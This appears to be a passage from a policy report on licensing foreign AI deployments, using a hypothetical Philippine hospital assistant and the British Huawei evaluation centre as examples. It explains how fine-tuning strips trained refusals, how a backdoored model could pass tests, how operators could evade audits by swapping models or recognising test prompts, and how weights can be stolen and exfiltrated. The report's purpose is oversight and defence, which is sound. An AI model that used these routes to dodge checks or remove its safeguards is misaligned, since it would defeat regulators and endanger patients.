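The rule affects American companies too. Ford applied to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus because workers in China install the car's US-developed software (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). Pirelli, the Italian tiremaker, feared a ban on one product because it had a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint. An importing country can therefore change how a foreign company is run, even without any power over that company, if access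 to the market is valuable enough.

Carmakers depend on suppliers' software, which they may not be able to inspect. BIS's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026), issued on June 18, lets these suppliers apply directly to add their products to a register of approved products. BIS can require a supplier to sign an agreement on how it will reduce the risks. Once a product is listed, carmakers can use it without getting their own authorization. This arrangement would suit AI well because the US company could show its confidential test results to Philippine officials once, and each hospital would only have to check the register.

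Congress may soon limit case-by-case approval. The House is due to vote in the week of December 7 on a bill to ban sales of Chinese vehicles, according to Dautermann (2026) in *Foley Automotive Update*.

### Driverless taxis, one city at a time

The US rule also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from offering commercial driverless services. Governments in the Gulf and Europe have instead let Chinese operators in gradually. These governments' permits resemble deployment licenses, since they cover a named operator in a stated area and specify whether a person must be in the car.

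WeRide, a company from Guangzhou, received a national license for self-driving vehicles in the United Arab Emirates in July 2023. It began carrying Uber passengers in Abu Dhabi in December 2024, with a safety operator in each car. In late 2025, more than two years after receiving the national license, it obtained a federal permit for driverless commercial trips. It had more than 100 robotaxis in the city by then. The first driverless Uber trips were limited to Yas Island, a leisure district.

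Baidu and Dubai's transport authority agreed in March 2025 to aim for 100 self-driving cars in the city by the end of that year and at least 1,000 by 2028. The authority first issued 50 test permits, then allowed tests without a safety driver from January 2026. The agreement gave Baidu a reason to invest, but the company still needed permission for each stage.

Under Swiss rules in force since March 2025, federal officials approve the self-driving vehicle, the canton approves the routes, and an operator in a control center must supervise the cars. WeRide received a driverless permit in November 2025 for the Furttal, a valley near Zurich. Baidu and the Swiss bus company PostBus planned a service of up to 25 cars farther east, starting with safety drivers and removing them by early 2027.

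Reporting duties let officials check whether an operator is ready for the next stage. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles is a useful model because it specifies which records to keep. The vehicle's owner must store data on events such as accidents, near misses and interventions by the remote supervisor, and the federal motor transport authority can demand that data. A foreign operator can't meet this requirement with a safety record from another country, such as one from Wuhan.

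The calculation used for safeguards tests also gives the distance a fleet needs to cover. To show with 95 percent confidence that injury crashes happen less than once per million kilometers, the cars have to drive about 3 million kilometers without one. A hundred cars each driving 200 kilometers a day would need 150 days, and ten cars would need more than four years. A very small trial can therefore reveal obvious faults but can't establish that a service is safe.

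Manila could introduce the hospital system in the same way. For the first few months, doctors would read every scan before seeing the model's answer. If the results were good, they could use the model's reading as a first draft, initially in one hospital. The US company would not have to reveal anything about its training methods.

Local trials show how a system has behaved on the roads or in hospital wards, but they might never reveal a hidden function or a security flaw. Officials have to examine the software itself to find those.

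### The British center that examined Huawei's code

Britain has made the most thorough public attempt to do this with a foreign supplier. The Chinese company Huawei sold equipment for British phone and broadband networks, and the government worried that China might exploit it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the center and employed its staff, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed the work. Employees needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

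This unusual arrangement seems to have kept the center fairly independent. An oversight board, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive with a Huawei executive as deputy, hired Ernst & Young to audit the center every year. The auditors found only minor problems, such as late deliveries from Huawei. In 2018 the center's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators, which shows that the center was not covering up for its owner.

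The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance, according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. The board's *Annual Report 2019* explains what had gone wrong.

#### Why the inspected code could not be matched

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Programs called build tools turn it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that equipment runs. The center's staff read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. The inspection was useful only if Huawei had built those binaries from the source code the staff read.

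The usual way to check that source code matches a product is to build the product again. If the center ran the source code through the same tools and got an equivalent binary, it would know that it had read the right code. The two files may differ in harmless details, such as the build date, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.

Huawei's build process made this nearly impossible. Its build computers didn't start clean and often held code from earlier products. Some tools could produce different binaries from the same source code, and the output of others depended on the computer's settings. Components with the same version number had different contents. The center in Banbury could not recreate many of Huawei's build environments, so when its binary differed from Huawei's, it could not reliably tell a harmless difference from a hidden change.

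Huawei supplied four products for a trial. The center managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it did not work with the rest of their networks. Checks on the others ran late. The center and the NCSC eventually agreed that Huawei should rebuild the whole process rather than keep trying to match individual products. They had been asking Huawei to properly track its software versions since 2010.

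#### Why the board gave only limited assurance

A perfect match would have proved only that the networks were running the code the center had read, not that the equipment was safe. Much of that code was bad. One version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

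Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory. The center found that on one exposed circuit board, about 11 percent of the direct calls to memory-copying functions went to unsafe ones. In places, the code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer who searched for the approved names would have missed the problem.

The NCSC attributed these defects, which any capable attacker could use, to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. This matters for AI licensing because a search for deliberate sabotage would have missed the problem. The board still gave some assurance because, after years of inspection, Britain understood the faults in its existing equipment fairly well, and in an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair it. Neither reason applied to new products.

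Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board dismissed this as a budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. The following year's findings included a flaw of "national significance", which Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

Matching eventually improved. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that in 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the center could link to their source code, and promised to do the same for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from that December. The board still saw no overall improvement in the software's quality that year.

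By then American sanctions were undermining the arrangement. The United States had put Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade blacklist in 2019, and because the center belonged to that subsidiary, its work suffered and it had to move to a new company. When Washington tightened its chip rules in May 2020, the NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to vouch for some future products and told operators to stop buying them. The government then decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. A third country's export controls can therefore cause an importer's inspection to fail even if the supplier cooperates.

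### What an importer can demand

Britain could choose what the center examined, tell operators what to buy and publish the findings, but it could not order engineers in Shenzhen to tidy up their code. The Philippines would have less influence over a US developer, but it could still make several demands that don't depend on controlling the developer's staff.

The most useful approach is to test the same files that the hospital will run. Britain struggled because it inspected source code and then had to prove that the binary was built from that code. For an AI model, the equivalent of source code is the training data and training program. Officials should test the finished weights instead of repeating the training, which would be very expensive and would probably not produce identical weights. They can record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if even one number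 in the file changes. If the copy in the Malaysian data center has the same hash as the tested copy, the weights are the same.

The filters, the standing instructions and the software that runs the model also need fingerprints, because changing any of them can change its answers. A matching fingerprint shows that the files are unchanged, but not that the model is safe. Nobody can find hidden behavior by reading a model's weights the way the center's staff could read source code, so a model trained to misbehave after a rare phrase might pass every test and still match its fingerprint. If the provider hosted the model, Manila would not have the files and would need attestation from the provider's servers.

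Officials can also ask to see live records and choose the questions themselves. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its official process for managing software components. NCSC staff then picked OpenSSL and had engineers query the company's development database on the spot. The results showed far too many approved versions of OpenSSL, including unsupported ones with known flaws. Philippine officials could do something similar by video. To check whether the US company investigates complaints, they could pick three from the past month and ask to see what happened to each.

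Missing a deadline needs to have consequences. Huawei had 12 weeks to deliver hardware that the center requested and 30 days to deliver source code, yet six of nine hardware deliveries in 2020 were late. The board accepted the delays because they had not held up the work. A license could bar more hospitals from joining the system while a request for evidence is overdue, which would give the provider's sales staff a reason to press its engineers to respond.

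The importer should choose what to inspect. In 2020 a contract dispute limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice, and the oversight board objected strongly. If the US company chose which version or language Manila tested, it would offer the best one.

A full evaluation center is probably too expensive for one hospital deployment. Huawei could justify paying for about 40 specialists because it supplied much of a national network, and as of 2020 it was still the only supplier for which the NCSC had agreed such a tailored plan. Southeast Asian governments could share a smaller team, funded by fees from every provider that wants to sell in the region. The providers should not employ the team, because a new regional body would find it hard to match the yearly audits and intelligence-level vetting that made this arrangement work in Britain.

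Some protections require no foreign cooperation beyond the initial sale. The hospital group can store a record of every request and answer in the Philippines, where officials can inspect it under Philippine law. It can withhold part of the US company's payment until the local trial is over. If the evidence is good for letters but poor for scans, officials can approve the system for letters and leave the scans to radiologists.

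## Keeping an approval valid when the model changes

Suppose both governments have approved the hospital assistant and hold a hash of every file they tested. Within months the US company will want to replace some of those files, because it has trained a better model, found a cheaper way to run the old one or discovered a flaw in a filter. A license that forbids every change would prevent the company from fixing the filter, but one that allows every change would soon cover a system that nobody has tested.

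### What can change after approval

A company can replace a hosted model's weights without changing the name it sells the model under, and the licensing officer's test results then no longer apply. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). The company listed the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could easily have missed the change.

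The hospital group might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the group's own records. This changes numbers throughout the model, so training on discharge letters can also change how it responds to unrelated requests.

Providers also compress models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) compared several models with their 8-bit versions. On a set of math problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored about 36 percent either way, but the 8-billion-parameter model dropped from about 20 to 15 percent when compressed. So an officer can't assume that a compressed model reads scans as well as the original.

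A system can change even if its weights stay the same. Three times in 2025, rogue employees or bad updates gave users of the social network X a version of the Grok chatbot with altered standing instructions. Chauvin and colleagues also mention an accidental change that year, when bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

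Adding tools or data connections doesn't change the model's weights, but it can undermine an approval more than other changes do. If the officer approved the assistant partly because it knew little about making poisons, a web search tool could supply the missing knowledge. Connecting an assistant that could previously only draft text to the pharmacy's ordering system would let it place wrong orders.

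Whether a change invalidates the approval depends on why the officer granted it. Fine-tuning matters most if the officer relied on the model's refusals, and compression matters most if the officer relied on its accuracy. A new page layout for the letters probably affects neither.

### How further training weakens safeguards

Refusals trained into a model are easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites nine earlier studies and reports that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a small batch of text.

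Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working. The hospital group could therefore weaken its model's refusals by accident just by training it on the group's own discharge letters.

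*Deep Ignorance* tests a different kind of protection, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on general tests.

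The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added afterward. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

These are small models, and multiple-choice questions about biology are only a rough measure of danger. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when given a passage containing it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defense withstood further training combined with supplied text. A search tool can supply such passages, which is another reason to treat adding one as a serious change.

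Filtering the training data would be of limited use for the hospital assistant because doctors need to be able to ask it what dose of morphine is lethal. Filtering also has to happen before training, so officials in Manila can ask whether the US company filtered its data, but they can't require it for a model that already exists.

Safeguards outside the weights survive fine-tuning as long as somebody keeps running them. If the US company hosts the model and checks every request with a separate filter, the hospital group's fine-tuning doesn't change the filter. But if the group has a copy installed on its own machines, it could switch the filter off. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose preventing this with a second processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor could ensure that a model runs only on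 approved devices and with the required safeguards in place. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules.

### Regulating changes

The simplest rule ties the license to one version, so any change in a hash ends the approval. This is easy to enforce but delays updates. If the US company improved a filter every week and officials took 90 days to review each application, about 13 applications would be pending at any time, and the hospitals would be using a filter three months out of date.

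The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the act. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider described in advance do not need a new assessment.

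Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If a hospital in Lisbon retrained the US company's scan reader so heavily that it no longer met the requirements, the hospital would have to get it assessed again. But a company often has to decide for itself whether its change is substantial, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which serves as an indicator. This threshold is a poor guide to whether a modification has removed safeguards. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training, so the EU threshold is roughly 600 times as high. Earlier protections failed after far shorter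 attacks.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes together with the product. Congress gave it this power over medical devices in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes it intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data and the results required
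- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a maker of software that reads medical scans might plan to retrain its model on images from new brands of scanner, and to release the retrained model only if it finds at least as many tumors as the current one in a fixed set of test images. Other significant changes still need a new application.

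The plan should compare each new version with the one officials originally approved, not just with the previous version. If each update may lower the share of tumors a system finds by one percentage point, five updates could lower it from 95 percent to 90 percent without breaking the rule.

A change plan works best where tests have known answers, as when doctors can agree on which scans show a tumor. A fixed test of refusals becomes less useful over time because nobody can list every trick a future attacker will try. Officials should therefore be stricter about planned changes to safeguards than about planned changes to accuracy.

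The best approach for AI deployments is probably to combine a version-specific license with a change plan. The license would list the hashes of the approved files. When the US company made a planned change and the new version passed the agreed tests, the company would add the new hash to the list. Officials would examine only changes outside the plan.

### Six updates to the hospital assistant

The table applies this approach to an assistant running on the Malaysian servers. The deadlines are illustrative.

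| Update | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The US company changes the order of sections in discharge letters | Free, with an entry in the change log | Only the layout changes |
| It tightens a filter after discovering a jailbreak | Notifiable within 24 hours | Waiting for approval would leave the hole open |
| It compresses the weights to 8 bits | Notifiable 30 days ahead, with new test results | Accuracy may fall |
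| The hospital group fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old letters | New approval | Even harmless training can weaken refusals |
| The hospital group connects the model to web search | New approval | The model gains information that the original tests left out |
| The US company installs a new generation of the model under the old name | New approval | The old test results no longer apply |

The changes a company is free to make should be set out in a short written list, because a company can easily misjudge which changes are minor. For example, an instruction to keep letters to one page looks like a layout change, but the model might drop a warning about drug interactions to make the text fit.

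The second row covers only stricter filters. Loosening a filter would need new approval, because it removes something the officer relied on. After tightening a filter, the company should also report within a week how many ordinary requests the system now refuses.

Fine-tuning could later require only a notice to officials instead of a new approval. If the hospital group wants to retrain the model every quarter on the same kind of letters, the first approval could include a plan for later rounds, with tests of refusals and accuracy after each one. Officials should also retest the whole system about once a year, because a model that passes after fine-tuning or compression alone may fail after both.

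### Fingerprints and attestation

The notification rules depend on companies reporting their changes, so officials also need a way to check which model is running. A hash helps only if somebody calculates it from the files in use. If the Malaysian firm emails the hash to Manila, an employee could calculate it from the approved file while the servers run a different one. British inspectors had a similar problem with Huawei, whose source code they could not match to the software on the networks.

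Attestation uses the chip to provide evidence of which program a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how this works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia builds secret keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then produces a signed report. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), such a report can prove that the expected program is running even though the verifier can't inspect the machine. If that program also hashes the weights, officials can compare the result with the hash on the license.

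Researchers have extended this to individual answers. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model's weights once per run and hashes each question and answer as it occurs, so a verifier can tell which model produced which answer. The system also records that a tool ran only after the request passed every applicable check. If a discharge letter caused harm, officials could establish whether the approved model wrote it.

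*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links the hash of a model's weights to its safety test results. The tester and the provider each load their material into the protected area in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's secrets. The system can also certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, which would help with the third update in the table. The certificate covers only the model's origin, so the company would still have to retest the compressed model's accuracy.

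The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same model on an unprotected AI chip. Cai and colleagues used the protection built into an H100 and lost less than 3 percent of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, though they tested a small model on a single chip. In 2025, this kind of protection did not yet cover a model spread over several chips.

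Ansari judged in April 2026 that attestation on AI chips still needed research before regulators could rely on it. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated attested use of models as "near-term", but that rating describes the commercial technology, not whether a regulator could depend on it. The paper also found that providers did not offer attestation through their customer APIs. The monthly attestation in the hospital license would therefore probably have to wait until providers had built it.

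With attestation, officials no longer have to trust the operator's word, but they must trust the chipmaker and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that attackers could tamper with the protected area to forge measurements. The Malaysian firm has physical access to its chips for years, so officials should combine attestation with the site inspections already in the license.

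### Comparing answers

If a provider offers no attestation, officials can still compare its service's answers with those of the approved model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to do this cheaply. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, several times each because models vary their answers. The auditor then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, and calculates:

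distance = similarity within the first group + similarity within the second group − 2 × similarity between the groups

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches one from the service at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both ran the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the distance reaches 12.

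In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test can't identify the cause, which might be compression, a watermark or an error in the settings. But some services' answers differed more from the original's than a different model's would have. In separate experiments, the test detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

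A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check based on their style of answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used it through Google, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Such identity checks can be wrong, but a hospital should not accept a drop that large whatever its cause. A license should therefore name both the model and the route through which the hospital gets it.

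A dishonest operator can also swap the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version, Gao's test detected the swap no better than chance. The operator might recognize test questions and send only those to the approved model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using natural questions and sending each only once.

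*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for partial swaps while allowing for the fact that honest providers run the same model with different settings. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the approved model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, as a change of settings would, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

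With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute model, the test caught the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged services that had made no swap in at most 6.9 percent of audits. The company's adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao's, caught none of the swaps in its main comparison. But *API-TAIL* never caught a 10 percent swap, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, run on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings.

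Other methods track a model over time and need no trusted copy. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to various next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of four providers they asked about earlier changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter provide these probabilities.

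The 2026 study that detected Together AI's switch avoids this limit. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs. Over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes among 53 services. Checking a service hourly this way would cost about 50 cents a year. Neither tracking method can distinguish a new model from new server software.

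| Method | What officials need | What they assume about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hash sent by the operator | The approved hash | It calculates the hash from the files it really runs |
| Attestation | Suitable chips and the approved hashes | It has not broken into the chips |
| Comparison with the approved model | A trusted copy of the weights, or answers recorded earlier | It treats test questions like any others |
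| Tracking over time | Answers recorded when the service began | It started with the approved model and doesn't recognize the test prompts |

The US company keeps its weights secret, so officials in Manila would probably have no trusted copy of the model. They could record the model's answers during the approval tests and compare later answers with them, or ask the company to deposit a sealed copy with a body both sides trust, such as Britain's AISI. Recording answers is cheaper, but officials would have to keep the questions secret and replace them after every approved update.

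Officials should expect false alarms. If each monthly audit had a 6.9 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest service, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 58 percent. After a flag, Manila should therefore ask for the attestation records from the hours in question and treat a missing or mismatched record as the breach. Even perfect records would cover only the licensed servers, so Manila would receive nothing about a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

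## What a license can do once model weights can be copied

The license for the hospital assistant names 13 servers in Malaysia. If an employee there copied the weights to a portable drive, the servers would keep running the approved files. The hashes would still match, the chips would still respond on time, and an inspector would count the same number of machines. The owner of a stolen lathe can see that it is missing, but skilled thieves can copy weights without altering the original file, according to SecurityWeek, so the owner of the weights may never learn of the theft.

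The copy also costs almost nothing. A one-terabyte drive is an ordinary purchase, while *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The copy carries no conditions, because the separate filters, the limit of 2,000 accounts and the doctor's signature bind the companies and hospitals in the deployment and are not part of the file. Trained refusals are part of the file, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them with a little fine-tuning.

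### Theft, publication and distillation

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral blamed a leak of one of its models on an employee of an early customer. Both companies had chosen their recipients, much as a licensing officer would, but after one leak they could no longer control who had the weights.

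A developer can also publish the weights lawfully, as US rules allow. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Any license condition therefore has to take effect before release. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, had refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

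Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of a more capable model. This requires only an account, not access to the weights, so keeping the weights on a guarded server in Virginia doesn't prevent it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, may have relied on distillation, but this is only an inference from its hacking and math skills, which lag behind its other results. American supporters of open weights increasingly regard the technique as legitimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that models made this way usually perform much worse than the original.

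License conditions can make distillation harder because the imitator needs a great many answers on many subjects. RAND recommends limiting how many answers one account can request. In the hospital deployment, the US company would also have good reason to investigate if someone used doctors' accounts to request thousands of solutions to programming problems. These checks work less well for a public chatbot, where an imitator can spread the requests over many accounts that have no declared purpose.

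A rival can also learn how a developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of this know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A deployment license has little effect on such leaks, since the hospital group and the Malaysian firm don't need to know how the US company trained the model.

### Ways to supply a model, ranked by control

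The table lists five ways the US company could supply the hospital group, from the most control to the least. "Sealed" means the customer has the machines, but the weights stay encrypted and only approved chips running approved software can unlock them.

| Supply method | What the US company can still do | Conditions that remain enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted in the United States | Change filters, watch requests, close accounts | All conditions on the model and its accounts |
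| Hosted abroad on the company's own servers | The same, subject to the host country's laws | The same, if the site is secure |
| Sealed on the customer's machines | Withhold the key, require approved software | Version, filters, named servers and account limit, until someone breaks the seal |
| Handed over to the customer | Withhold updates, sue for breach of contract | The customer's promises, which inspectors can check only at sites they know about |
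| Published | Almost nothing | Duties on the hospitals themselves, such as the doctor's signature |

Control falls most sharply when the company hands over unencrypted weights. If the copy is encrypted, the company can stop the model from starting by withholding the key. Once the hospital group has a usable copy, the company and officials have to discover a breach and then persuade or force the group to stop. The group may well keep its promises, but they would not bind someone who stole a copy from it.

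The Malaysian firm owns the servers in the hospital deployment, so the US company should treat the weights as a sealed copy on another company's machines. If the US company ran its own servers in Malaysia, it could choose the staff and guards, but it would still have to obey Malaysian courts.

The ranking also assumes that control by the US company is desirable, which is how an official in Washington would see it. For officials in Manila, hosting in Virginia means that patient records leave the country and that a letter like the one Anthropic received could cut off the hospitals. A sealed copy hosted closer to the Philippines wouldn't solve the second problem if the key still had to come from the United States. Published weights would solve it, because the developer can't change or withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. AISI lists this as a benefit of publishing weights.

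The risk of theft also grows with the number of sites. If each site had a 1 percent chance per year of having its copy stolen, and these risks were independent, a company with 20 sites would have an 18 percent chance of at least one theft each year, and one theft would be as damaging as 20. Serving many customers from a few well-guarded data centers is therefore safer than giving each customer a sealed copy.

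### Security levels for weights held abroad

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It defines five security levels, each based on which attackers it should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logs of who has used sensitive files |
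| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and encrypted processing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

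A license could require one of these levels, but officials need to choose one that the provider can reach. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend. Its design has no connection to outside networks and is intended for developing models and using them inside the company. It would not suit a service that sends letters to hospitals every few seconds, so requiring SL5 for the hospital deployment would amount to refusing the license.

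SL3 seems reasonable if the hospital's model can do little that published models can't. If it had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, officials would worry about foreign intelligence services and should ask for at least SL4. Even leading developers may not meet that standard. The protections Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included more than 100 security controls, but were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

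The January 2025 controls on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. According to Mondaq, they would have let companies from low-risk countries store the most advanced weights in some other countries, but only in facilities that met certain restrictions. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a draft on AI data center security that NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2026. Once final, the draft might give licensing officers a common standard to cite.

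#### Encrypted processing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area of the chip, where the machine's operator can't read them. The US company sends an encrypted file and releases the key only if the chip's attestation matches the license, so a Malaysian administrator who copied the disk couldn't read the weights.

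The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step in protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. It still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs do not claim to withstand physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromised that processor might reach the weights.

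Physical attacks matter most for sealed copies, because the customer's staff can open the server at any time. In the hospital deployment, encrypted processing should protect the weights from a dishonest administrator working remotely, but it can't replace the guards or a rule that nobody enters the server room alone.

#### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are large files, limiting how much data a data center can send out per second makes a model slower to steal and gives the company more time to notice the theft. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. Some experts in RAND's study thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate customers.

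The time needed is the size of the file in bits divided by the number of bits sent per second. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the times are:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

A terabyte is a realistic size for a large model's weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model during a single night shift at a gigabit per second, but at 10 megabits per second the theft would have to go unnoticed for more than a week.

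The hospital deployment could work under a much lower limit on outgoing data than most services. Scans are large, but they travel into the data center, and only text comes out. If the hospitals produced 11,000 letters a day at 5 kilobytes each, the servers would send out 55 megabytes a day, or about 5 kilobits per second on average. A limit of 100 kilobits per second would be about 20 times that average, which leaves room for busy periods. A public service that sends images and video to millions of people could not work under such a limit.

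These times could be shorter. Brown and colleagues shrank a small test model 16-fold with little loss of ability, and a similar reduction would cut the 2.5 years to about two months.

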